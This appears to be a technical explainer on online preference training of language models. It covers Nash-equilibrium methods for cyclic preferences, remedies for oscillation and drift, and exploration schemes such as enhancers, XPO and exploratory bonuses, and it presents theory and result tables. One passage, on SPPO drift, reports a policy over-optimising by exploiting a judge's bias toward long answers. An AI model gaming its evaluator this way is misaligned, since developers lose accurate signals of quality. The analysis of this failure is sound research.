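Tiapkin and colleagues first tried rock–paper–scissors with a reference model that chose the three moves 61%, 33% and 6% of the time. At τ = 0.01, Nash Prox and an extragradient method (explained below) followed steadier paths than online IPO. The extragradient method did better early on and Nash Prox later. No method reduced its suboptimality at every step.

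The larger synthetic game, in which online DPO diverged, had 100 possible responses. A random matrix represented each prompt and determined the preferences, and a small neural network learned to choose a response. Tiapkin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and averaged the results over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox came closest to the Nash policy. Gradually updating its anchor worked better than replacing it every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. The extragradient method was stable in rock–paper–scissors but not stable enough in this larger game.

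In the language-model experiment, Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with each method on about 80,000 prompts. They had the 27-billion-parameter judge compare every pair of answers in both orders, and discarded the roughly 40% of comparisons in which its choice changed with the order. The table gives the percentage of the remaining comparisons that the row's method won.

| | vs starting model | vs online DPO | vs online IPO |
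|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |

The margins of error in comparisons between trained models are about 1.7 points, so Nash Prox's lead is larger than sampling noise. But part of the lead may come from tuning. Tiapkin and colleagues tried nine combinations of learning rate and τ for every method, and for Nash Prox they also searched three anchor schedules. They chose the winning settings with the same judge that made the final comparison.

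The selected settings also had different targets, with τ = 0.001 for Nash Prox and 0.01 for online IPO. Online IPO was also tried at 0.001 but did better at 0.01. One would expect this if the second anchor keeps training stable under a weaker reference penalty, but each method had only one final run.

The results don't show that Nash Prox has any advantage on cyclic preferences. If each trained model had a single Bradley–Terry score, Nash Prox's win rate against online DPO and online DPO's win rate against online IPO would predict that Nash Prox beats online IPO 56.2% of the time, which is almost exactly the observed rate.

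### Predicting the next opponent

Circling is partly a problem of timing: each update responds to an opponent that is about to change. *Optimistic* methods try to anticipate the change. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, apply this idea in Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO). If r_t(y) = P(y ≻ π_t), the change in a response's log-probability is, up to a constant shared by all responses,

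η · [2r_t(y) − r_{t−1}(y)].

Suppose C's win rate has risen from 52% to 56%. The update uses 60%, as if the trend will continue. In the running example at η = 1, this makes the swings shrink by 27% per loop instead of growing by 37%.

ONPO implements the update with an auxiliary policy. In each round, it draws pairs from the current policy, labels them, and trains the auxiliary policy on them. It then trains the next policy from that auxiliary policy on the same labels, using the latest win rates to predict the next ones. This roughly doubles the training but requires no extra labelling.

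Zhang and colleagues proved that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/T over T rounds, compared with 1/√T for the ordinary update. Cutting the bound tenfold therefore takes ten times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many for the ordinary update. The theorem covers only the average policy, but the algorithm returns the last one. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Zhang and colleagues report relative gains over the strongest baseline of 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B.

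An *extragradient* method takes a trial step to get the next opponent instead of forecasting it. It measures win rates against the trial policy, returns to the starting policy, and uses those win rates to take the real step. In the running example, this damps the swings about as well as ONPO's update, but each update needs a second set of pairs and labels to measure win rates against the trial policy.

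*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* applies this method to preference training. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that its policy-gradient form requires sampling uniformly from all possible responses, which is impractical for text. They also left EGPO out of their language-model experiment because its reference code repeatedly unloads and reloads the optimiser. They estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, the same as for Nash-MD.

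### Several past policies at once

In *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that training against one opponent leads to oscillation and a narrow view of people's preferences. They study a game in which each policy faces several others. The ideal update starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' policies and favours responses with high average win rates against them. The paper's guarantee, like SPPO's, covers only the average policy.

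The practical method, TD-MNPO, takes its additional players from earlier rounds. Its loss fits

log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − Σ_j λ_j log[π_{t−j}(y_w)/π_{t−j}(y_l)]

to a target gap, where the weights λ_j say how much each recent policy counts. Both responses come from the current policy, so the labels still measure win rates against that policy alone. The older policies supply no responses to beat and therefore act as anchors. In the running example at η = 1, giving the previous policy a weight of one third and the current one two thirds cuts the growth of the swings from 37% to 13% per loop, which slows the spiral but doesn't reverse it.

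Wu, Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-it for three rounds, with GPT-5-mini as the final judge. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and win rates on Arena-Hard.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% |

TD-MNPO's lead over INPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 is small but repeatable. Over three runs, TD-MNPO averaged 57.2% and INPO 56.2%, with standard deviations of at most 0.1 points. TD-MNPO also led under two other judges. Going from two players to three raised its score from 54.3% to 57.3%, and a fourth player added only 0.15 points.

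The number of players can't explain the lead over INPO, because by Wu, Huang and colleagues' count INPO also has three: the learner, the current policy and the reference model. The two methods differ in their choice of anchors and probably in their tuning. The researchers searched several weights for the past policies and five step sizes for TD-MNPO, but ran INPO with its published settings. The labels came from a reward model that scores each response separately, so the training data contained no preference cycles within a prompt.

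Another version, HT-MNPO, trains three policies side by side, each with its own reward model. It has no convergence guarantee because the players' payoffs no longer add up to a constant. The three policies scored between 56.0% and 59.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, each about two to four points above its average score in two-policy runs. On Arena-Hard, all three scored below TD-MNPO.

### Drift without a penalty

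A policy can also get worse without circling. SPPO penalises each step away from the current policy, but the current policy moves every round, so nothing limits the total distance. After T exact rounds, the log-odds between two responses have shifted by

η · Σ_t [P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)].

If the judge's bias toward long answers keeps giving one response a 10-point advantage in win rate, the shift in log-odds grows by 0.1η every round. A reference penalty limits the long-run shift from the same advantage to at most 0.1/τ. Zhang and colleagues leave this penalty out of ONPO because they consider the penalty on each step sufficient, but they overlook how small errors accumulate.

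Tang and colleagues tested for drift by running SPPO for nine rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the small PairRM model as the judge.

| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

The length-controlled win rate peaked in round 3, while the answers kept getting longer. Tang and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which the policy exploits the judge's mistakes. Repeating prompts may have contributed, because they had split the prompts into three sets, so nine rounds would have to reuse them.

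RSPO adds a penalty to SPPO's loss for moving away from the reference model. Using KL(π ‖ π_ref) as the penalty raised the third-round score to 34.2%. Combining it with KL(π_ref ‖ π), which grows when the policy gives low probability to responses that the reference model is likely to produce, raised the score to 35.4%. With Llama-3-8B, RSPO reached 43.7%, compared with 38.8% for SPPO. Unlike SPPO, RSPO is guaranteed to converge in its last iterate when updates are exact.

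The gains are large, but the explanation is less certain. Tang and colleagues say the penalty requires no other changes to SPPO's settings. If they kept η at 1,000, their penalty weight of 0.5 corresponds to a τ of at most about 0.0005, which is very weak. The Llama model's answers were also longer than SPPO's, at 2,504 characters against 2,066, which would be unexpected if the penalty were keeping the model closer to the reference model.

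### Matching the remedy to the symptom

Win rates between checkpoints help distinguish circling from drift. In circling, a recent checkpoint loses to a much older one, and the pattern repeats. In drift, the training judge keeps preferring newer checkpoints while an independent judge's ratings fall, often as answers grow longer. The matches below between problems and methods are inferred from how each method works, because the experiments above didn't test them.

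| Remedy | Extra memory | Extra sampling, labels or training | When to try it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All past policies | One checkpoint per round | Fictitious play also draws responses from old checkpoints | Checkpoints beat one another in a ring, and serving several models is affordable |
| Moving-average opponent (Nash-EMA) | One model copy | Responses from the averaged model | The policy overreacts to its latest version, and the reference penalty is strong enough to offset the lag |
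| Refreshed anchor (MPO) | One model copy | No extra labels | Training is stable, but the fixed reference model holds back progress |
| Proximal anchor (Nash Prox) | One model copy, or a small adapter | One more probability calculation per response | Swings appear at the desired τ and disappear at a larger one |
| Forecast opponent (ONPO) | One auxiliary model | A second training pass on the same labels | Swings are regular and labels are expensive |
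| Trial opponent (EGPO) | A saved copy of the model and optimiser state | A second set of responses and labels per update | Swings are regular and the judge is cheap |
| Several past anchors (TD-MNPO) | One checkpoint per anchor | One probability calculation per anchor | Each round undoes part of the previous round's progress |
| Reference penalty (RSPO) | The reference model | One probability calculation per response | The training judge's ratings rise while an independent judge's fall |

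## Pairing the current best guess with a response chosen for uncertainty

An exploit–explore pair is meant to find comparisons that might prove the current policy wrong, whereas the remedies for circling and drift only change how a policy learns from responses it already gives. Ye and colleagues worked out how to choose such pairs for general preferences, including cyclic ones. They call the current best policy the *main agent* and the policy chosen for uncertainty the *enhancer*.

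### One policy to win and another to learn from

Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a preference function P̂ to all the labels collected so far.
2. Compute the Nash policy of the game in which P̂ replaces the true preferences. This policy is the main agent.
3. Find the policy whose win rate against the main agent is most uncertain, given the labels. This policy is the enhancer.
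4. For each prompt in a large batch, draw one response from each policy, ask the judge which is better, and store the label.

In INPO, each label updates the policy directly, so both responses must be independent draws from the current policy. Here the labels only train P̂, and a label on any pair of responses is a fair observation of people's preference between them. The developer can therefore choose any pair without biasing the target.

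Suppose that in the running example the developer has compared A with B 500 times and B with C 500 times, but A with C only 20 times, and C won 9 of those 20. People prefer C to A 60% of the time, but C would still win 9 or fewer of 20 comparisons about one time in eight. As with the mistaken judge model described earlier, the main agent then always answers A if there is no reference penalty. Self-play would compare A only with itself, so the mistake would never be corrected.

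The evidence on A against C is the weakest, so the enhancer always answers C. If the next 400 comparisons go as expected, C will have won about 59% of all its comparisons with A, revealing a cycle that self-play would have missed. The Nash policy of the refitted game then gives A, B and C probabilities of about 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2, close to the true Nash policy.

### The information ratio and the eluder coefficient

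Ye and colleagues measure uncertainty with the *information ratio*. It considers every preference function P′ that the developer's model could represent, and asks how far P′ could differ from P̂ on a new matchup compared with how far it differs on past pairs:

Γ(π₁, π₂) = max over P′ of |P′(π₁ ≻ π₂) − P̂(π₁ ≻ π₂)| / √(λ + S(P′)).

S(P′) is the average squared difference between P′ and P̂ on each past round's pairs, summed over those rounds. The small constant λ prevents division by zero. A high ratio means two preference functions can agree on almost everything the judge has labelled and still disagree about the new matchup.

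If each preference in a table can vary separately, the ratio for two responses is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the judge has compared them. In the example, that gives 0.045 for A against B and 0.224 for A against C. A neural network doesn't treat each pair separately, so a label on one pair also reduces the uncertainty about similar pairs.

A policy's ratio against itself is zero, because every preference function gives it a win rate of exactly one half. Self-play can still be informative, since a pair drawn from one policy may contain two different responses. But the policy's overall win rate against itself gives no information about another policy it is never compared with.

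The *eluder coefficient* limits how long the surprises can continue. It is the sum of the squared information ratios over T rounds, each capped at 1, for the sequence of policies that makes the total largest. If the developer keeps comparing the same two responses in a table, the squared ratios run 1, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and total only about 8.5 after 1,000 rounds. The coefficient is larger for a more flexible class of preference functions because each label rules out less.

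### Why the method must succeed in some round

Let d be the eluder coefficient, |𝒫| the number of preference functions under consideration, and δ the accepted chance of failure. Ye and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds T is at least 2d and each round has

m = 18T · log(2T|𝒫|/δ)/ε²

labels, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no rival scores more than ½ + ε against the main agent from at least one of the rounds. The payoff includes the reference penalty, and the duality gap is at most 2ε.

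No rival beats the main agent in the fitted game, because the main agent is that game's Nash policy. In the real game, a rival can therefore beat it only to the extent that P̂ is wrong about their matchup, and this error is at most the information ratio times the fitting error on past data. The best rival is unknown, but the enhancer has the highest information ratio of any policy, so its ratio is an upper bound on the best rival's. Over 2d or more rounds, the squared ratios sum to at most d, so at least one of them is no larger than ½. Larger batches reduce the fitting error, which reduces the rival's possible advantage.

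The argument fails if a second draw from the main agent replaces the enhancer. The ratio is then zero in every round, no matter how much a rival could gain.

The bound is very conservative. With an eluder coefficient of 10, a million candidate preference functions, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 0.1, it requires 20 rounds of about 740,000 labels each, nearly 15 million in all. It also assumes that the true preferences are among the candidates and that the developer can compute each fitted game's Nash policy exactly. It guarantees one good round but does not identify which one. Ye and colleagues use a validation set to choose among the main agents.

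A refined version requires the enhancer's KL divergence from the main agent, multiplied by τ, to stay below a limit that grows with the uncertainty the enhancer provides. The best rival always meets this condition, so the argument still holds. As more labels reduce the uncertainty, the limit tightens and the enhancer converges to the main agent's policy, which turns the exploit–explore pair into a self-play pair.

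### In practice, the enhancer is the best of four

The practical version approximates both policies because nobody can search every language model for the one with the highest information ratio, and because the ratio has no formula for a neural network.

The method computes a Nash policy for the main agent by running online IPO on self-play pairs labeled by the fitted preference model. It improves that model using exploit–explore pairs labeled by the real judge.

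To choose the enhancer's response, Ye and colleagues draw n responses from the main agent, run a tournament among them with the real judge, and keep the winner. They used n = 4. If a single score ranks the responses, the KL divergence between this best-of-n policy and the main agent is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.64 for n = 4. By comparison, they measured an average divergence of 456 between two instruction-tuned Gemma models with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

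The best-of-4 policy can at most quadruple a response's probability, because a response has to be among the four draws to win. The earlier policy gives A 98% of the time and B and C 1% each. Best-of-4 raises the share of pairs that compare A with C from about one in 50 to about one in 21 if the judge always returns the majority's verdict. If a single person decides each match, the share is only about one in 42, because C usually loses one of the two matches it needs to win. With an exact enhancer that always answered C, almost every pair would compare A with C.

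Best-of-4 also selects for quality instead of uncertainty. When a single score ranks the responses, the best of four beats a fifth, independent draw four times in five, so the judge's label is fairly predictable. If the tournament used the fitted model instead of the real judge, the example's mistaken P̂ would reject C whenever it appeared alongside A. The resulting pairs resemble those that SPPO and INPO select. Self-play and exploit–explore pairing therefore differ much more in theory than in the data they collect.

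### The experiment has no arm without the explorer

Ye and colleagues started from Zephyr-SFT-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, and used about 60,000 training prompts. In place of human raters, they used an 8-billion-parameter preference model trained on about 700,000 comparisons. They ran the online method for three rounds, restarting the policy from the original checkpoint each time. The offline methods learned from one labelled pair per prompt, drawn before training began.

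| Method | Win rate against offline IPO (training judge) | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.1% | 4.63% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.33% |
| Offline IPO | – | 9.36% |
| Online method with best-of-4 enhancer | 78% | 17.67% |

The online method nearly doubled the AlpacaEval score, but the gain can't be credited to exploration because the method also had fresh responses from improving policies, a preference model to query during training, and more labels. The experiments didn't include the same loop with two ordinary draws from the main agent. Calandriello and colleagues had already found that online IPO did much better than offline IPO without any explorer.

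The main agent was probably not close to the Nash policy either. IPO did not converge properly when it used each response's total log-probability, so Ye and colleagues divided that total by the response's length. For two 200-token responses, this weakens the effective penalty by a factor of 200, so their τ of 0.1 is equivalent to a τ of about 0.0005.

### The same scheme with scores

The idea of a main agent and an enhancer began with the Bradley–Terry model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) analysed online training with scores and a KL penalty in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. The main agent maximises the fitted score minus the penalty. DPO on all the data so far approximates this agent without a separate score model.

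Suppose each response's score is a weighted sum of d features, such as accuracy and length. Comparing two responses gives information about the weights of the features in which they differ. If all past pairs differed in length but hardly in accuracy, the weight on accuracy is still uncertain, so the enhancer should produce a response that differs from the main agent's in accuracy. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) restates the resulting guarantee that, up to logarithmic factors, about d rounds of d/ε² labels each are enough for the policy from one of those rounds to come within ε of the best.

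But exploration with scores can't recover a cyclic preference. In the example with 420 comparisons of A and C, the Bradley–Terry fit still ranks A first, so a policy that maximises the score always answers A. Adding more comparisons of A and C never produces the mixture. C eventually takes first place, and the policy switches to always answering C, which loses to B 70% of the time.

In their practical recipe, Dong and colleagues sample eight responses from the current policy, four at a temperature of 1.0 and four at 0.7 (a higher temperature gives more varied text). A reward model scores them, and the best and worst form the pair. They reason that there should be more to learn from two policies that differ as much as possible while staying close to the main agent. They also list simpler ways of exploring that large developers have used. Anthropic paired checkpoints from different stages of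 training, and Meta varied the temperature for Llama 2.

The experiment used a reward model instead of a pairwise judge, partly to save compute, since a reward model needs only one evaluation per response. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO and 10.2% for the starting model. This experiment also did not test online training without the explorer.

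### XPO changes the loss instead of the sampling

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, argue that a policy can't be relied on to find good responses by chance. They constructed a case with only two responses, in which the reference model rarely gives the better one. They proved that online DPO has a substantial chance of still being far from the best policy after ½ · e^(1/(8τ)) pairs. Here τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the formula gives about 260 pairs at τ = 0.02 and about 134,000 at τ = 0.01. Weakening the penalty lets the policy move further from the reference model but doesn't help it find better responses.

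Their method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model. It then minimises

−Σ log σ(τ h(y_w, y_l)) + α Σ log π(y_ref)

over all the pairs collected so far. The first sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The second makes the responses drawn from the reference model less likely, and the weight α sets how strongly.

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this *optimism*, which means acting as if the best possibility consistent with the data were true. In DPO, the quantity τ log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] stands for a response's score minus the value the policy can achieve on that prompt. If the scores of the reference responses are already known, lowering their probabilities amounts to assuming a higher achievable value, which must come from other responses. Probability moves to those responses, and the next labels show whether their scores justify the shift.

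The second response comes from the reference model because, as Xie and colleagues note, drawing both responses from the current policy can stop the method from exploring at small τ, even when the reference model covers the good responses. Other sources also work in theory, including any fixed policy or an even mixture of all past policies.

The number of pairs XPO needs grows with *coverability*, which measures how well a single, ideally chosen distribution could cover every response that any candidate policy favours. In the two-response case, an even mix covers both to within a factor of two, however rarely the reference model produces the better one. The proof, like the one for the enhancer, uses the fact that errors on new pairs can't keep exceeding errors on old ones. However, the guarantee contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of possible scores, and it requires an exact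 solution to a training problem that gets harder as τ shrinks. It also assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and Xie and colleagues leave general preferences to future work.

They tested XPO with the same starting model and prompts as Dong and colleagues, and measured all the scores below themselves. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Responses per prompt | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
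|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 9.1% | 9.4% | 73.5% |
| Iterative DPO, no bonus | 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% | 72.9% |
| XPO | 2 | 29.4% | 27.2% | 76.0% |
| Final model from RLHF Workflow | 8 | 31.7% | 23.1% | 78.6% |

XPO beats iterative DPO by about two points on each chat benchmark, but Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these results by three or four points.

The table also comes closest to providing the missing comparison for best-of-n exploration. Pairing the best and worst of eight responses scored 4.4 points higher on AlpacaEval than pairing two ordinary responses, but 1.8 points lower on Arena-Hard. Training without an explorer produced most of the improvement over the starting model.

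### Bonuses that cancel out

Two similar methods, SELM and VPO, appeared at about the same time as XPO. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind them. The theoretical bonus favours scores under which the best achievable payoff is high, and the easiest way to raise that payoff is to add the same constant to every response's score. But comparisons and the trained policy depend only on differences between scores, so with the usual KL penalty the bonus does not change the policy. With some other penalties, it pulls the policy toward responses that the reference model already gives often.

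The versions used in practice avoid this problem through approximations. XPO, for example, treats the scores of the reference responses as fixed, which rules out adding a constant to every score. Li and colleagues accept that the practical bonuses in XPO, SELM and VPO encourage exploration, and count them as special cases of their *general exploratory bonus*.

Their condition for a working bonus is that it raises a response's probability more strongly the less often earlier policies produced that response. Since nobody can compute that frequency, they use the reference model as a stand-in. One suitable bonus, −π(y) averaged over responses from the reference model, lowers the probability of common answers. In practice they apply it only to responses that lost their comparisons, so that it doesn't also lower the probability of the winners.

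On ordinary chat prompts, the gains were small. With Llama-3-8B and the KL penalty, iterative DPO scored 25.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and training with each of three versions of the new bonus gave 28.3%, 26.1% and 24.9%. On held-out training-style prompts, XPO did slightly worse than DPO with Llama (72.4% against 73.1%) and slightly better with Mistral (79.7% against 78.4%). The sampled text was also hardly more varied, with the share of distinct four-word sequences rising from 84.2% to at most 84.5%.

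The result was clearer on harder problems. Li and colleagues removed every mathematics problem that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000. They used an automatic checker as the judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each trained model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | DPO | With exploratory bonus (three versions) |
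|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

This result fits the theory, because exploration should help most when good responses are rare and the judge can recognise them. It provides little evidence about cyclic preferences, since the checker only marks an answer as right or wrong.

### What each method costs to run

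Exploring with the bonuses takes the least work, because they reuse responses that the developer has already sampled. Selecting among several responses takes more, especially with human raters. A four-way tournament takes three comparisons before the final pair gets its label, so each stored label requires four judgements.

| Method | Pair that the judge labels | Responses per prompt | Other costs |
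|---|---|---|---|
| Exact enhancer | Main agent and most uncertain policy | 2 | A search over all policies, which is infeasible for a language model |
| Best-of-4 enhancer (Ye and colleagues) | Main agent and tournament winner | 4, or 5 with a separate draw for the main agent | Three tournament comparisons, plus a new preference model and a restarted policy every round |
| Best against worst of 8 (Dong and colleagues) | Highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response | 8 | One reward-model score per response |
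| XPO | Current policy and reference model | 2 | One extra term in the loss |
| General exploratory bonus | Same as the DPO loop it modifies | No extra responses | One extra term in the loss, with a weight to tune |

Ye and colleagues ran their experiments on eight 40 GB A100 GPUs. Dong and colleagues halved their training time by continuing from the previous round's policy instead of restarting, and saw no loss in quality. They report eight responses per prompt in their algorithm but 16 in their description of data generation, so a round of 20,000 prompts took either 160,000 or 320,000 responses.

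The main hidden difficulty with the bonuses is tuning their weights. In the mathematics experiment, the weights for the three versions were 50, 0.05 and 0.000005. Li and colleagues therefore recommend scaling the bonus relative to the main loss, and found stable results when it was between a millionth and a hundredth of that loss.

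## How much each way of pairing learns from a comparison

A label can be completely unpredictable and still give no information about which hypothesis is true. Suppose a developer has two equally likely hypotheses about a pair of responses. Under one, people prefer the first response 90% of the time, and under the other, 10%. Before the label arrives, both outcomes are equally likely, so the developer has one bit of uncertainty about it. Knowing which hypothesis was true would still leave 0.47 bits, because people sometimes choose the less popular response. The label therefore gives 0.53 bits of information about which hypothesis is true. If the two responses are nearly identical, both hypotheses predict a 50% preference. The label still has one bit of uncertainty, but it gives no information about the hypotheses because each outcome is equally likely under both.

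In general, if H(p) is the uncertainty of a label that comes out one way with probability p, then

information = H(average of the predicted probabilities) − average of H(predicted probability).

A pair on which people are evenly split is therefore a good one to label only if the developer is unsure what the split is.

In the running example, a developer might want to know whether people prefer C to A 60% of the time or 45%. One comparison of C with A gives 0.016 bits of information about which is right, about a thirtieth of the first figure. Under the earlier policy that gives A 98% of the time, only one self-play pair in 51 compares C with A, so the average falls to 0.0003 bits per pair. Pairing the policy with an enhancer that always answers C raises the average back to 0.016 bits.

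These figures matter most when people supply the labels and the developer keeps them to fit a preference function. INPO has no preference function, so each update needs labels, even ones the developer could have predicted.

### Weak opponents make poor teachers

Self-play pairs do well at separating good responses from slightly better ones. For example, there may be two good responses, A and B, among many poor ones. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats any poor response 98% of the time, then under the Bradley–Terry model A beats a poor response 98.7% of the time, only 0.7 percentage points more often than B does.

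Suppose the developer doesn't know which of the two good responses is better. Comparing them directly yields 0.029 bits of information. Comparing one of them with a poor response yields about 0.0005 bits, some 60 times less, because the good response wins nearly every time, whichever of the two is better. When a policy has learned to avoid poor responses, self-play often pairs the two good ones.

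The source of the pairs changes the IPO update in the same way. If 90% of the sampled responses are poor and two good ones make up the rest, the good ones' average win rates differ by 1.6 percentage points. If only 10% are poor, the difference is 9.1 points, and IPO's target for the log-odds between the two good responses is almost six times as large. Chen, He and colleagues proved this more generally for preferences that follow a ranking and grow stronger the further apart two responses are ranked. When there are a few good responses and many poor ones, sampling the good ones more often widens the gaps IPO learns between them.

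They see this as both good and bad, because the policy tells good responses apart better but also becomes less varied. Repeating the process with aggressive updates can make the policy collapse onto very few responses. The theorem also requires a strong ranking. Chen and colleagues constructed cases with weaker but still cycle-free preferences in which the choice of sampling distribution can put the best response in any position except last.

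### Ten thousand comparisons of one response with itself

Self-play does badly when the good responses are rare. Nan and colleagues built an example with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, unrelated to the A, B and C of the running example. Response *a* always beats *b*, *b* always beats *c*, and *a* ties with *c*. The reference model gives *a* and *c* a probability of e^(−1/(4τ)) each, and *b* the rest. They adapted the idea from a two-response example that Xie and colleagues used against online DPO.

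At τ = 0.02, *a* and *c* each have a probability of about one in 268,000. Ten rounds of 1,000 self-play pairs contain 20,000 responses. If the policy stays at the reference model, the chance that all of them are *b* is

(1 − 2e^(−12.5))^20,000 ≈ 86%.

Every pair then consists of two copies of *b*, so the 10,000 labels carry no information. A single comparison of *a* with *b* could show which of them always wins.

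The missing responses matter a lot. Solving the Nash condition at τ = 0.02 gives a policy that answers *a* 79% of the time, *b* 3% and *c* 18%, and this policy beats the reference model in 80% of comparisons. A rival that always answers *a* scores 0.75 against the reference model, even after the penalty for departing from it, so the reference model has a duality gap of 0.5.

The example contains no cycle, since nothing beats *a*. Self-play fails here only because *a* is rare.

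Nan and colleagues used the example to prove a lower bound for INPO. If INPO draws n pairs in each of the rounds 0 to T, and

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap stays above a fixed positive constant in every round. For ten rounds of 1,000 pairs at τ = 0.02, this guarantees failure with a probability of at least 85%, almost the exact figure.

When INPO has seen only *b*, both responses in each pair are the same, so their log-probabilities cancel and every policy minimises the loss equally well. The proof assumes that INPO then keeps the reference model. Gradient descent on a table of probabilities would also keep it, because the gradient is zero. A neural network that saw many different wordings of *b* would change somewhat, but not necessarily in a useful direction.

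The proposition proves that such a game exists, but not how often real prompts resemble it. The reference model in the example also gets worse as τ shrinks, so an even chance of seeing *a* or *c* takes 26 pairs at τ = 0.05, about 46,500 at τ = 0.02 and about 12 billion at τ = 0.01. With a fixed reference model, a smaller τ would not make good responses any rarer. Missing them would matter more, though, because the Nash policy can multiply the reference model's odds between two responses by up to e^(1/τ), so at small τ it can give high probability to even extremely rare responses.

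### Greedy pairs: the best guess against the reference model

Another result seems to point the other way. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a developer can learn general preferences quickly without any explorer. Each round of their method works like this:

1. Draw one response from the Nash policy of the fitted preference function and one from the reference model.
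2. Get a label and refit the preference function to all the labels so far.
3. Compute the new fitted game's Nash policy.

They call this *greedy sampling* because it uses the fitted preferences as they are, with no allowance for uncertainty.

*Regret* is the sum over rounds of how far the best rival's score exceeds one half. Over T rounds, greedy sampling's regret grows only in proportion to log T, whereas the earlier guarantee by Ye and colleagues for exploit–explore pairs implies growth in proportion to √T.

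The logarithm comes from the KL penalty. Suppose the fitted win rates are wrong by e. The Nash condition divides win rates by τ, so the policy's log-odds are wrong by about e/τ. Because the penalty makes the payoff curve smoothly around its peak, a policy slightly off the peak loses only about e²/τ. If errors shrink like 1/√t after t labels, the loss in round t shrinks like 1/t, and the total over T rounds grows like log T. Without the penalty, the loss is proportional to e, and the total grows like √T. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, proved that the e² bound needs only a strongly convex penalty, such as KL.

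All of this assumes that the labels reduce the errors that matter. Wu, Yang and colleagues ensure this by observing that, whatever the preferences are, the Nash policy gives each response between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ) times its probability under the reference model. The reference model therefore produces every response that a Nash policy could favour, though perhaps very rarely. This argument adds a factor of exp(1/τ) to the regret bound, and Lee and colleagues have a larger exponent, 9/τ.

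The factor e^(1/τ) reconciles the two results. At τ = 0.02, it is about 5 × 10²¹. Keeping the reference model forever in the example loses 0.25 per round, so even without its other factors, the greedy bound improves on that only after more than 10²² rounds. The lower bound covers much earlier rounds, before either *a* or *c* has appeared in INPO's data.

The same example delays greedy sampling too. Until *a* or *c* is sampled, the labels give no information about either, and the fit may treat all three responses as tied. The fitted Nash policy is then the reference model, so greedy sampling draws the same useless pairs as INPO and has the same 86% chance of missing both. Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. The example suggests that some exponential factor is necessary unless the fit happens to favour *a* before there is any evidence for it, though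 the exponent in the example is only 1/(4τ).

Late in training, the policy may beat the reference model nearly every time. The second response in a greedy pair is then usually weak, so the label gives little information about which of two good responses is better.

In a small simulation with six possible responses, Wu, Yang and colleagues compared greedy pairs with tournament selection among one or three candidates from the fitted Nash policy. With one candidate, there is nothing to select, so the pair is an ordinary self-play pair. All three versions had similar regret, with greedy pairs slightly worse as the rounds went on. The simulation used τ = 1, where exp(1/τ) is only 2.7, so it provides little evidence about how the methods compare when good responses are extremely rare.

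### Assuming that someone else can explore

Lee and colleagues removed the exponential factor by replacing the reference model with a policy that covers the space of responses well. Their model describes each response by d features and sets

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where φ(y) is the list of features and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. Swapping the responses flips the sign inside σ, so the two preferences sum to 1. With two features, each response is a point on a plane, and three points spaced evenly around a circle beat one another in a ring. The model can therefore represent cycles, which a Bradley–Terry score can't.

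The key quantity is C_min, which measures how much the exploring policy varies along the feature direction it varies least in. Pairing the fitted Nash policy with that policy gives regret of at most about

d⁴ · (log T)²/(τ · C_min),

apart from constants. A second bound, which grows like √T and doesn't depend on τ, takes over when the penalty is weak.

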